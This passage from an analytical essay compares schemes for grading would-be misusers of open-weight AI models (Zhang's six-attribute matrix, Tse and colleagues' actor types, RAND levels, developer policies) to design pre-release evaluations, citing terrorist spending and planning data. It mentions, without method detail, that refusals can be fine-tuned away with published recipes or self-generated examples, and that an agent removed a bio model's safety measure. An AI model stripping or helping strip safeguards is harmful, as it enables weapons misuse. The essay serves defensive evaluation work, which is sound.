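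Opportunity becomes an obstacle again when the attacker uses the modified model. A hacker still has to get into the victim's network, and someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory. An evaluator could score this stage separately, but GlobalPlatform notes that existing practice doesn't really consider attacks with several parts. A single total also wouldn't show whether an attack scored highly because the model is hard to modify or because the victim is hard to reach, and only the difficulty of modifying the model depends on its developer.

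Scores can also go out of date. Common Criteria's official evaluation method, *CEM:2022* (2022), covers products containing parts that evaluators have already examined. Evaluators don't normally have to investigate flaws that were publicly known at the time of the earlier examination, but they do if new technology has made a flaw much easier to exploit. Fine-tuning will probably get cheaper, so an open-weight model's score would need the same kind of review. The new score couldn't undo the release, but it could affect the decision about the next model.

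### What Zhang borrowed for AI

Zhang bases a scale of technical skill with AI models on the STIX sophistication levels. In STIX, attackers begin by using tools they don't understand, then learn to adapt and build tools, and finally discover previously unknown flaws. Zhang's scale follows the same order, starting with people who type prompts into an existing service, followed by those who run a model themselves, build systems around it, change its weights, and make breakthroughs that extend what is possible. Zhang checks these steps against courses on language models.

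Zhang's steps improve on borrowing the STIX levels directly. Zhang objects that STIX's fields are meant as labels for sharing intelligence, not as a graded scale for designing tests. This seems fair, since the sophistication levels don't specify a budget, a deadline or a number of people. More importantly, a high STIX level shows that somebody can find flaws in software, but not whether they can train a model. Zhang's steps show whether an attacker can train one, and they help an assessor decide whether to test the model as released or fine-tune it first.

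The order of the steps fits hacking better than fine-tuning. In hacking, finding a new flaw is usually harder than exploiting a known one. But a person can change a model's weights without discovering anything, by following a published method for removing refusals. Zhang places everyone who can manipulate weights directly at the fourth of five levels, "expert", whether they can do ordinary fine-tuning or train a model from scratch. By STIX's logic, someone who follows a published fine-tuning recipe is closer to a toolkit user, two levels below STIX's own "expert".

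The highest cyber tiers have no obvious counterpart. States in Tier V create flaws in products because they can't otherwise get in, whereas an attacker who has downloaded a model already has full control of it. A state could tamper with a model before its release, for example by slipping harmful material into the training data. That would threaten the model's users, and an assessor would need different tests to detect it.

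### Why records of past attacks help less before a release

STIX, the Defense Science Board's tiers and the points method are all used to estimate what an attacker or an attack requires. Other cybersecurity frameworks classify what attackers do. The Cyber Kill Chain, developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides a cyberattack into seven stages: the attacker studies the target, prepares a weapon, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs malicious software, takes remote control and carries out their goal. Defenders try to interrupt the attack at one of these stages. The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a database of tactics that attackers have used in real incidents. Security teams use it to imitate known attackers and find gaps in their own defences. A related catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

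Zhang argues that such frameworks suit investigations better than release decisions because they describe attackers by their past actions. The people who misuse a new model may not have attacked anything before. An entry in ATT&CK can show how a group once stole passwords, but not whether the group has a machine-learning engineer or how many months it could spend on training.

The Defense Science Board gives another reason for caution about inferring an attacker's resources from past attacks, although it wasn't writing about these catalogues. Higher-tier attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide among the many less capable attackers and keep their best techniques secret, so their recorded behaviour makes them look weaker than they are. Lower-tier attackers can look stronger than they are because they can use sophisticated tools that other people built. Attack toolkits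 sold for between $40 and $4,000 when the Board's task force wrote.

Zhang's contrast between behaviour and resources is a little too sharp, however, since Zhang's own profile draws on both kinds of work. Its infrastructure attribute draws on the Cyber Kill Chain and on the Diamond Model, a framework for analysing break-ins that distinguishes infrastructure the attacker owns from infrastructure the attacker uses through somebody else. This distinction applies well to fine-tuning, because a researcher who trains a model on a university's computers may lose access if an administrator notices, while a group with its own chips doesn't face that risk.

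The catalogues also help assessors choose what to test. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, they can take tasks from each stage of the Kill Chain and see where the model succeeds. How much the model is trained beforehand and how many attempts it gets at each task still depend on the attacker tier.

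## Which tiers have been proposed for people who modify released weights, and what does each possess?

Unlike the cybersecurity scales, the open-weight risk framework from Tse and colleagues sorts potential attackers by what they can do with weights they have already downloaded. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, produced the framework with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Z.AI releases open-weight models itself, so it knows the practical difficulties but also has an interest in rules it can accept.

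### Four types of actor

Ordinary users don't change the weights. They run the model with existing software and get around its refusals with published jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) or other ready-made tools.

Skilled developers change the weights with public tools for fine-tuning and for model editing, which alters selected weights directly instead of training the model on examples. They work on a single node (one computer or server).

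Professional teams have the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight in the model. They can also build software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks, and they can optimise the whole system.

Well-resourced actors have technical expertise, proprietary data, and money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

The first three types differ mainly in the method of modification and the engineering it takes, so they are easy to turn into tests: jailbreaks on the unmodified model, fine-tuning on one server, and full fine-tuning with added tools.

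But Tse and colleagues give no dollar figures, headcounts or deadlines, and they don't specify what any of the four types knows about biology, chemistry or hacking. The top type, a "developer team", is especially vague because it could be a start-up with thirty staff or a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing. The attacker whom Wallace and colleagues simulated, with millions of dollars for computing, could be a professional team or a well-resourced actor, depending on which developer the reader has in mind.

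This matters less for the framework's own purpose than for a tester, who needs more detail to set a budget and recruit participants. Tse and colleagues use the types to judge who could realistically exploit a model, and weigh that against the model's capabilities, the setting in which people use it and society's ability to withstand the harm. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration.

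### How much can someone do on one machine?

The skilled-developer type exists because researchers have made fine-tuning much cheaper. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes several of the methods. The best known is LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the count of numbers to train about 10,000-fold and appeared to work as well as full fine-tuning. Combining LoRA with quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold.

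Even so, "one machine" could mean a gaming computer with a single graphics card or a server with eight H100 chips. At Zhang's estimate of roughly $40,000 per chip, that server's chips would cost about $320,000 to buy, although a developer could rent them for a short job for far less.

A person's type also depends on which model they have downloaded. Somebody who can retrain a small model at home might be only an ordinary user of Kimi K3, whose weights are too large to fit on an eight-chip server at their published size.

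People can also pool their machines. Chan and colleagues describe decentralised training, in which computers in different places train one model over slow connections. In one experiment, this took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as training in a modern data centre, even though the network was 100 times slower. Another option is to train copies of the same model for different skills and then merge them. Twenty skilled developers who cooperated like this might have a professional team's computing power without its engineering experience, so they don't clearly belong to any of the four types.

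Chan and colleagues make a simpler distinction, between small non-state groups and wealthy organisations such as large companies and states. The wealthy organisations can adapt models anyway, so cheaper fine-tuning mainly changes what the small groups can do. They consider a group that already wants to carry out a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning wouldn't change its reasons for attacking, but a model trained to coach the group would make an attack easier. Cheaper fine-tuning might also help states monitor such groups or retaliate against them, which would make an attack harder. They expect the first effect to be larger, but acknowledge substantial uncertainty about whether attackers or defenders gain more as models improve.

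Their argument gives the direction of the effect but doesn't estimate its size, and in 2023 they added that the models of the time didn't seem to help with chemical attacks. The argument also assumes that the group can find suitable training data, which is much harder for some purposes than for others. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Almost anybody who can fine-tune a model therefore has enough data to remove its refusals. Access to data distinguishes attackers when they want to teach the model something new, and the framework mentions proprietary data only for well-resourced actors.

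### Grading AI skill and biology separately

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a different kind of scheme in *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse* (2024), a report by Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson. As Zhang describes it, the scheme separates individuals from groups and grades each on their ability to do AI research, train foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), customise models and do biological research.

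Customisation is the ability most directly relevant to released weights, since it includes fine-tuning. The ability to train a foundation model matters less, because the developer has already trained the model. But someone who has trained large models will know how to run a long fine-tuning job across many chips and how to tell when it is going wrong. Skill in AI research would help an attacker defeat a new kind of safeguard if nobody had published a method for doing so.

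The Centre's scheme includes a grade for biology, which fills the largest gap in Tse and colleagues' four types. Tse and colleagues would call a virologist who can't program an ordinary user and a programmer who knows no virology a skilled developer, and they would have no way to record what the virologist knows. The Centre's scheme would give the two people very different grades.

Other work on biological misuse divides attackers more coarsely. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes scientific novices from experts and says novices are more likely to produce a known pathogen or toxin than a new one, with or without AI. A 2024 publication from CNAS, a think tank in Washington, contrasts states with lone wolves, terrorists and apocalyptic groups, whose attempts at biological attacks have had limited success. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of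 Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, treats individuals and very small groups as a single threat and leaves misuse by states for separate analysis.

All three divisions could put an experienced machine-learning engineer in the same category as someone who has never programmed, if neither knew any biology and both worked alone. This is a serious limitation when assessing open-weight models. In a case study in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a person without biology expertise used an AI coding agent to fine-tune an open biological model and effectively remove a safety measure.

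### Partial tiers in company policies

Some developers' safety policies also contain something like a set of tiers. Meta's policy of April 2026 has one of the longest lists in Zhang's survey. For chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, it includes actors of low and moderate skill, small cells of such actors, high-skilled actors, a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors, and "a group with extensive resources". The policy gives no figures for these terms, but Meta says it considers an attacker's access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories when it models threats.

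Microsoft's February 2025 policy is more concrete about knowledge. It describes an expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field, and a medium-skilled actor as someone with, for example, an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Anthropic's lower category includes people with undergraduate degrees in those subjects, working alone or in relatively small teams. Its stronger attackers include "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

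A degree is easy to check when recruiting participants for a test, but it isn't much evidence that someone can fine-tune a model. A PhD in microbiology and a PhD in machine learning both count as advanced education, but they prepare an attacker for different parts of the work. Zhang collected descriptions from twelve developers, and only those from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, mention fine-tuning, along with prompt engineering and tool use. G42 also refers to someone with only introductory experience of biology. An assessor could combine the two into a usable attacker profile, a biology beginner who can fine-tune a model, but would still have to choose a budget and timetable.

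### What each type has

The table matches three of these schemes to the labels hobbyist, organised group and state programme. The match is approximate, particularly for the Centre's groups, which could be criminal gangs or government laboratories. "Not stated" means that Tse and colleagues omit the point from their definition. The rows for the Centre and Meta follow Zhang's account, and a dash marks a detail that Zhang doesn't give.

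| Nearest label | Type | Machine-learning skill | Compute | Data | Domain knowledge | People | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Ordinary users (framework) | Run models and use ready-made bypass tools | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hobbyist | Skilled developers (framework) | Fine-tune and edit models with public tools | One machine | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
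| Hobbyist | Individuals (Centre) | Graded for research, training and customisation | – | – | Graded for biology | One | – |
| Hobbyist or small group | Small cells of low or moderate skill (Meta) | – | – | – | Low or moderate skill, field unclear | A small cell | – |
| Organised group | Professional teams (framework) | Full fine-tuning, model editing, agent and system engineering | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A team of unstated size | Not stated |
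| Organised group | Well-resourced group of high-skilled actors (Meta) | – | "Well-resourced", no figure | – | High skill, field unclear | A group | – |
| Organised group or state programme | Groups (Centre) | Graded for research, training and customisation | – | – | Graded for biology | More than one | – |
| State programme | Well-resourced actors (framework) | Technical expertise, not specified further | Comparable to a developer team | Proprietary | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
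| State programme | Group with extensive resources (Meta) | – | "Extensive resources", no figure | – | – | A group | – |

The facilities column is empty. A scheme for people who modify models can omit laboratories if someone else will use the modified model, but an assessor then has to describe that user separately.

The columns for data and domain knowledge are nearly as empty for Tse and colleagues' four attacker types. This matters little if the attacker only wants to remove refusals. It matters more if the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable defences available. Such a model has much less hidden knowledge to unlock, so the attacker has to supply what is missing. Two skilled developers with the same computer and tools could then get very different results if only one of them knows which papers to use.

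### A professional engineer working alone

Suppose a machine-learning engineer who trains large models for a living spends her evenings working alone on a downloaded one, with $10,000 to spend. She is a hobbyist by headcount but has the skills of a professional team.

RAND's OC2 matches her headcount and budget, but it assumes skill in information security, not in training models. The Centre's scheme would show her as an individual with strong AI skills but weak biology skills.

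Tse and colleagues define professional teams by engineering capacity and don't set a minimum size, so their definition could arguably include her despite the word "team". Whether she belongs in that tier depends on the size of the model. She can fully fine-tune a small model on a single rented server and use most of a team's methods. She would know how to spread the training of the largest models across many servers but couldn't pay for many hours of it, which leaves her closer to a skilled developer.

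An attacker working alone also has less time than a team to collect material, write training tasks and check the results. This matters less in hacking, where a computer can often check whether an attempt has worked, than in biology, where a person has to judge the answers.

An assessor who treats every individual as a hobbyist will probably test a short training run with default settings, and will underestimate a skilled engineer working alone. A better test would give one experienced engineer the budget such a person would have and let that engineer choose the method. The result would apply to a small share of the people who download the model, but the group isn't tiny, because many companies employ people with these skills.

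### A weapons programme without a training team

A state weapons programme can have the opposite problem. It might have forty biologists, secure laboratories and plenty of money, but nobody who has trained a language model.

The programme resembles a well-resourced actor but lacks the technical expertise that Tse and colleagues include in their definition, along with data and money. Classified by method alone, it would be an ordinary user, the same type as a teenager who downloads a chatbot. The Centre's scheme describes it more sensibly, as a group with a high grade for biology and low grades for the three AI abilities.

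The programme may not need to train anything. Its staff could download a copy whose refusals someone else has removed, ask precise questions and test the answers in their own laboratories. Even without a training team, they could make use of the programme's proprietary data by giving the model internal documents to consult while it works, which takes much less machine-learning skill than fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues warn that filtering the training data doesn't prevent this, because a model can use dangerous information that it receives later.

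Governments can also pay for engineers, but some can get them faster than others. CNAS notes that the US State Department has expressed concern about possible biological weapons capabilities in North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. The AI industries of these countries differ widely in size. A government with large domestic AI companies could perhaps borrow a team within weeks. A more isolated one might have to train its own people or recruit foreigners, and each new recruit could expose a secret programme.

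An assessor could handle this uncertainty by running two tests of the programme. In the first, experienced biologists would use a model without refusals and a collection of relevant documents, with no further training of the model. The second would add a team of professional engineers and a large computing budget. If the biologists get dangerous help in the first test, the assessor doesn't need to find out whether the programme could hire the engineers.

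## Can one scale describe an attacker, or are several needed?

An engineer working alone and a weapons programme without a training team are hard to place in a tier because each is strong in some abilities and weak in others. An assessor can give such an attacker one overall level or rate each ability separately.

### The case for one scale

With a single scale, a company can state a requirement in a few words. RAND's security levels, which match its operational capacities, work this way. In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a company chooses level 4 for its model weights and level 2 for its research techniques because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Anyone who knows the scale can tell which attackers the company expects to stop. A developer could write a similar rule for releases, promising not to publish a model that would substantially help anyone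 up to a certain tier. With six separate ratings, the developer would first have to decide which of thousands of combinations the promise covers.

Organisations that describe attackers in detail may still keep a few broad levels. Cyber Prep, MITRE's (2021) method for planning an organisation's cyber defences, describes attackers in detail by their intent, scope, timeframe and capabilities. It also sorts them into five classes, each with a matching class of defence strategy. MITRE explains that it uses the five classes "for ease of exposition".

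Officials can also use a single level to warn a company about an attacker without revealing secrets. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, sets out eight levels for this purpose. Electricity companies need to know how capable their likely attackers are, but most details about the strongest ones are classified. An intelligence agency can tell a company to prepare for a Level 3 attacker without naming the group or revealing what the agency knows about it. A government that knew of a secret weapons programme could warn the developer of an open-weight model in the same way.

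To build the levels, Duggan and colleagues rated attackers on six attributes: intensity (how much they will risk for their goal), stealth, time, number of technical staff, knowledge (rated separately for computers and physical systems), and ability to get someone inside a restricted system. These ratings allow 3,888 combinations, and they kept eight. If an attacker matches none of the eight, the analyst picks the most similar one.

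### What a single level hides

The eight levels rank attackers with different strengths on one scale, which can mislead a defender. Level 2 is more dangerous than Level 3, but its attackers have expert knowledge of physical systems and only intermediate knowledge of computers, while Level 3 attackers have the reverse. An electricity company that prepared for Level 2 might still have network defences too weak for Level 3.

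Duggan and colleagues also assume that some strengths go together. They write that no attribute depends on another, but also that attackers with more technical staff necessarily have more knowledge. Their own levels contradict the second claim, since Level 7 attackers have tens of technical staff and little knowledge, while Level 6 attackers have only a few staff and more knowledge. They also say that one person or a handful of people won't have expert knowledge, because they can't run a research programme. If the scheme covered biology, this would rule out a virologist acting alone.

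Attackers are hard to rank on one scale because they differ in several ways. One attacker clearly outranks another only if they are at least as strong in every respect and stronger in at least one. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each strength matters, such as whether six extra months make up for knowing less biology. The answer depends on the attack, since knowing biology helps a great deal with growing a virus but not with breaking into a bank.

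Zhang gives the example of a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or equipment but considerable knowledge and plenty of time. On a single scale, a low level would understate the cell's knowledge, a high level would overstate its money and equipment, and a middle level would do both.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang instead proposes a matrix of six attributes, each with its own tiers. It is the most detailed scheme of its kind for open-weight models, but it comes from a master's capstone project, which Zhang submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026 and later posted on arXiv, a public archive that doesn't peer-review papers.

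Zhang followed Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann's 2013 method for building classifications, which starts with one overarching characteristic. Zhang chose the capacities that would help someone use AI systems to cause harm, so the matrix omits motive, which MITRE includes. Zhang then looked for capacities that recur in four sources: RAND's operational-capacity levels, another RAND report on the steps towards a biological weapon, a 2001 analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and the Cyber Kill Chain. For example, money, time and organisation came from RAND's levels, and domain knowledge from the work on weapons.

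| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Basic: prompts a model through an existing interface | Intermediate: runs and controls their own copy | Advanced: builds workflows and infrastructure around models | Expert: changes the weights | Pioneer: redefines what people think possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Uninformed: no relevant knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow protocols | Educated: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach | Skilled: does the work and solves problems independently | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery and innovates |
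| Organisational capacity (C) | Siloed: up to four people who do everything | Group: about 4 to 12 people with an informal leader | Specialised: 12 to 30 people with defined roles | Structured: 30 to 100 people under a central command | Institutional: 100 or more people with a system for keeping knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional resources | Dedicated: purpose-built resources under their own control | Extensive: large facilities they can keep running | No tier |
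| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

The technical sophistication tiers come from Zhang, who adapted them from STIX. An attacker's rating depends on the most advanced thing they can do with a model, so someone who can connect it to other software for long tasks reaches S3.

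The lower tiers of domain knowledge differ mainly in how much a person has learned about the field, and the upper ones in what the person can do in practice. Zhang draws on research into tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully write down. A person at P3 can plan an experiment, while a person at P4 can run it and work out why it failed. That boundary probably matters a good deal for language models, which can supply written knowledge more easily than practical skill.

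Each step in organisational capacity adds one feature. A C2 group has a leader, a C3 group also divides the work into roles, and a C4 organisation adds central command. A C5 organisation can also keep its knowledge when individuals leave. The headcounts are approximate, and an unusual group may fit one tier by size and another by structure.

The infrastructure tiers depend first on access, then on control, then on scale. The boundary between I2 and I3 is whether the attacker borrows or owns the infrastructure, a distinction Zhang took from the Diamond Model. An I4 attacker runs large facilities for as long as necessary.

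Infrastructure covers what attackers already have, and financial capacity covers what they could buy. Zhang based the money and time boundaries mainly on data from past attacks. Duggan and colleagues had decided against using money to set an attacker's level, because a currency's value changes and is hard to translate into ability. That objection applies to both Zhang's and RAND's fixed dollar limits.

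Five attributes have five tiers and one has four, so the matrix has 29 tiers and allows 12,500 profiles. An assessor can also enter a range, such as T1 to T3 for anyone with a month or less.

If an assessor picked two of the 12,500 profiles at random, there would be only about a 10% chance that one clearly outranked the other. The figure for real attackers is probably higher, since attackers with more money tend to have more staff and equipment. Some of the profiles could hardly exist, such as two people who run a network of large, permanent facilities. But Zhang offers no data on how closely the six attributes rise together in real attackers, so it is hard to tell how much information a single scale would lose.

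### Two attackers who need different tests

The first of Zhang's two examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher with the profile [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. These ratings mean that the researcher can run a model, has graduate training, works alone with university equipment, and has a budget of less than $1,000 and a timeframe of one to six months.

This attacker already knows much of what a chatbot could explain about microbiology. Zhang thinks the model would be more useful as a collaborator that helps plan the work and deal with practical obstacles. The assessor should therefore set long planning tasks and give less weight to biology quizzes. Participants should have a doctorate or similar experience, since second-year undergraduates would need help with things the attacker already knows.

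Zhang also suggests giving the model hints about the steps an attacker could manage without it. Otherwise, the model might fail at an early step that the attacker would have done unaided, and the assessor would not find out whether the model could help with later ones.

The second example is a group of five financially motivated criminals with the profile [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. They can build software around a model and have between $50,000 and $1 million, but they know little about their target and want to finish within a week.

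For this group, Zhang recommends testing whether the model can fill gaps in their knowledge. The assessor would measure how much the model speeds up research on a victim and whether it lets people carry out attacks that would normally require more expertise. Participants would work as a team over several connected sessions, because testing one person in one sitting could underestimate a group that divides up the work. The test's budget should also be realistic for such a group.

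The researcher has more knowledge and time, and the criminals have more of everything else, so neither outranks the other. As Zhang points out, an assessor could describe both as "moderately capable actors" and then use the same test for both, which would probably suit neither. A biology quiz for novices would show little about what the researcher could gain, and a months-long planning task would be irrelevant to criminals with a week.

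### Do the ratings match the descriptions?

Neither attacker reaches S4, the first tier where attackers change a model's weights. Zhang recommends fine-tuning the model only in tests for S4, so an assessor who followed both examples would test the model as the developer released it. This omission is surprising in a paper about open-weight models. Testing only the released version may be realistic, since many attackers will never fine-tune a model, but an S2 attacker can download a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. The S2 rating would not prompt the assessor to test such a copy.

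S4 is also very broad, since it covers both simple refusal removal and training a model from scratch. The financial rating partly separates these attackers, because Zhang gives training a leading model as an example of spending over $10 million. But a rich group that can only follow a published recipe and a rich group that could build a leading model would both get S4 and F5. An assessor would need to split S4 into at least two tiers, one for people who follow recipes and one for people who can design their own training.

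The infrastructure attribute has a similar problem because it combines laboratories with computing. Zhang's examples for I4 include both high-security biological laboratories and enough computing to train a leading model. A weapons programme with excellent laboratories and no chips would get the same rating as an AI company with no laboratory. Zhang designed the matrix to show differences that a single number would hide, but the infrastructure rating still hides this one, which matters a great deal for fine-tuning.

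Some of the ratings also don't fit Zhang's own descriptions:

- Zhang rates the researcher S2, for someone who runs their own copy of a model, but describes "minimal experience with AI systems beyond the basic consumer interfaces". That sounds like S1. The difference affects the test, because an S1 attacker may be using a service whose operator still filters requests.
- Zhang describes the criminals as having "intermediate" fluency with AI but rates them S3, which is the "advanced" tier. "Intermediate" is the name of S2.
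- The criminals get I3, for infrastructure under their own control, although the text says they rent it. The owner could cut them off, which is how Zhang distinguishes I2 from I3. They might even be I1, which includes computing that anyone can buy.
- Their P2 rating seems to reflect how little they know about their target. Zhang defines this attribute as knowledge of the field, in this case hacking. Experienced hackers may know nothing about a particular hospital's network, and the Common Criteria method scores these two kinds of knowledge separately.

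Four of the twelve ratings are questionable, even though the same person designed the tiers, wrote the descriptions and chose the ratings. Other assessors would probably disagree at least as often, but Zhang reports no study of whether two people would give the same attacker the same ratings. The tiers also overlap, since a group of twelve people fits both C2 and C3. Zhang nevertheless judged that the matrix met all thirteen conditions from the method of Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, including one that neighbouring tiers shouldn't overlap.

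Small disagreements would add up across six attributes. If two assessors agreed 90% of the time on each attribute, and their disagreements were independent, they would produce identical profiles only 53% of the time. At 80% agreement, the figure would be 26%. Several developers could measure actual agreement with little effort by independently rating the same two dozen written descriptions. A single scale would need the same check, although assessors would have less to disagree about.

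Separate ratings do let readers find such errors. If Zhang had placed the criminals in the middle tier of a single scale, nobody could have noticed that Zhang had assumed they owned their servers.

### Could a few standard profiles do the job?

An assessor can't test 12,500 attackers, so any practical version of the matrix needs a short list. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes one such list, in which the chipmaker Intel used eight attributes to define 22 standard attackers, ranging from industrial spies to untrained employees. A risk manager can look up the relevant ones instead of rating an attacker from scratch. In a later message to the group that maintains STIX (archived by OASIS, 2016), Casey explained that Intel's team first developed a full set of attributes and then used it to create the standard attackers. Zhang has done the equivalent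 of the first step.

Twenty-two profiles would be too many for most model releases, since each may require its own participants, equipment and training runs. The following six are only an illustration, but they cover attackers with very different strengths:

| Standard profile | Ratings | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who removes refusals with a published recipe | S4, P1, C1, I1, F1, T2 | Novices use a copy without refusals |
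| Biologist working alone | S2, P4, C1, I2, F1, T4 | Experienced biologists plan a project with the model |
| Machine-learning engineer working alone | S4, P1, C1, I1, F2, T4 | One engineer chooses how to train the model on a small budget |
| Criminal hacking group | S3, P4, C2, I2, F3, T4 | Skilled hackers work together over several sessions |
| Well-funded training team | S4, P4, C3, I3, F4, T4 | Engineers and field experts train the model on harmful tasks |
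| Weapons programme without a training team | S2, P5, C4, I4, F5, T5 | Leading experts use the model with their own documents |

The novice's and the engineer's ratings differ only in money and time, although the most important difference between the two attackers is skill. A usable list would therefore need to divide S4 first. The weapons programme's I4 rating also needs a note on whether it refers to laboratories, computing or both.

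Some attackers would still fall between the profiles. Under Duggan and colleagues' rule, the assessor would choose the most similar profile, which could be dangerous before a release. For example, a biologist who can also fine-tune a small model is closest to the biologist in the table, but the test for that profile is run without changing the weights, so it would miss any capabilities she could add by fine-tuning.

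A safer rule would be to choose a profile at least as strong as the attacker on every attribute. For this biologist, that means the well-funded training team. If the team can't get a model to do anything dangerous, she probably can't either. If the team succeeds, the assessor learns less about her, because she has far less money. The assessor would then need to run a smaller test with her budget.

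This rule works for estimating what an attacker could achieve in total, but not for estimating uplift, which may be greatest for a novice. To measure uplift, an assessor still has to test novices.

Standard profiles would keep most of the matrix's detail if developers published the ratings along with the names. The names alone would soon become as vague as "well-resourced" is now, because one developer could use "biologist working alone" for a first-year doctoral student and another could use it for a professor. If the ratings were published, a developer could report that it had used the standard biologist profile but changed her budget to $20,000, and readers would know what was different. Zhang wants developers to set such details before testing starts.

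Someone would also have to keep the list up to date. Duggan and colleagues recommended updating their levels periodically, and adding new attributes if attackers developed new kinds of capability. Intel's list grew only from 22 standard attackers in 2007 to 23 in 2016. A list for open-weight models would probably need revising more often, because new tools can quickly change what a person working alone can do with a model.

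## Where are the boundaries between tiers drawn, and on what evidence?

A profile such as "biologist working alone" depends on the figures behind its ratings. RAND and Zhang both give figures for money, time and people, so an assessor can compare their tier boundaries.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, RAND | Up to $1,000 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
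| Money, Zhang | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time, RAND | Several days | Several weeks | Several months | A year | Years |
| Time, Zhang | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |
| People, RAND | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| People, Zhang | Up to 4 | About 4 to 12 | 12 to 30 | 30 to 100 | 100 or more |

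RAND's and Zhang's schemes share three dollar thresholds: $1,000, $1 million and $10 million. Zhang drew on RAND's levels, so the match isn't independent confirmation, and RAND gives no calculation for its figures.

The time limits differ much more. A level 3 attacker has several months under RAND's definition and at most a month under Zhang's. If a report says "level 3" without naming the scheme, readers could misjudge the attacker's time by a factor of five or more.

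The tiers are also wide. Zhang's second money tier covers a fifty-fold range, so an attacker with $1,100 is in the same tier as one with $49,000.

### What attackers have spent

Zhang set the spending boundaries between tiers by looking for clusters in what attackers had spent, then checked each tier against the prices of computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. The largest set of cases comes from *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, Oftedal's 2015 study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), which covers forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. According to Zhang, nearly all of the plots cost less than $50,000. Three quarters cost an estimated $10,000 or less, according to the study's summary.

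That second figure supports RAND's boundary at $10,000 over Zhang's at $50,000, at least for attackers of this kind. A $10,000 boundary would separate the typical plot from the most expensive quarter of plots, while almost every plot costs less than $50,000.

Zhang relies on a few individual cases for the tiers above $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the third tier. The main example in the fourth is the ransomware group Conti, which spent $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, according to a 2022 news report that Zhang uses. The example in the fifth is Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, which cost $69 million.

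The $1 million line could sit anywhere between $900,000 and $6 million, and the $10 million line anywhere between $6 million and $69 million, without moving any of these cases to another tier. The cases show no natural break at either point, though round numbers are convenient and an assessor has to draw the lines somewhere. Zhang's price checks help an assessor see what a tier can buy, but not where one kind of attacker stops and another begins. Zhang accepts that the top tier is a preliminary attempt because there is so little data on expensive operations.

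The figures for these cases also cover different things. September 11's covers one coordinated attack, Aum Shinrikyo's covers a whole weapons programme, and Conti's covers a year of running an organisation that attacked many victims. If Conti had carried out a hundred attacks that year, the average would be $60,000 per attack, which falls in the third tier. RAND's budgets are explicitly for a single operation, so even where the two schemes set the same boundary, they may place the same group on different sides of it.

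More fundamentally, a tier is supposed to describe what an attacker could afford, and spending shows only what the attack cost. Someone who stabs a politician spends almost nothing but may have thousands in the bank. Many attackers chose cheap methods, perhaps because those were the ones they knew how to use. If a model taught them how to carry out a more demanding attack, they might spend more. FFI reports that European cells increasingly financed themselves through legal activities, with less support from organised groups. That probably limits most cells to what a few people can earn or borrow, but the limit could still be several times what they spent.

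Judging by the European plots, small terrorist cells have mostly spent thousands of dollars, or low tens of thousands, so a test with a $10,000 budget roughly matches what such a cell has been willing to spend. That budget is a poor estimate of the most a cell could raise if it thought a model was worth the money.

### How long terrorists plan

For time, Zhang draws on a database of terrorism cases in US federal courts. The researchers who maintain it, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, could date both the preparations and the attack, or planned attack, for 272 incidents between 1980 and 2016. They sorted the length of planning into four roughly equal groups:

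| Length of planning | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20 days | 26.0% |
| 21 to 95 days | 26.0% |
| 96 to 285 days | 23.8% |
| 286 days or more | 24.2% |

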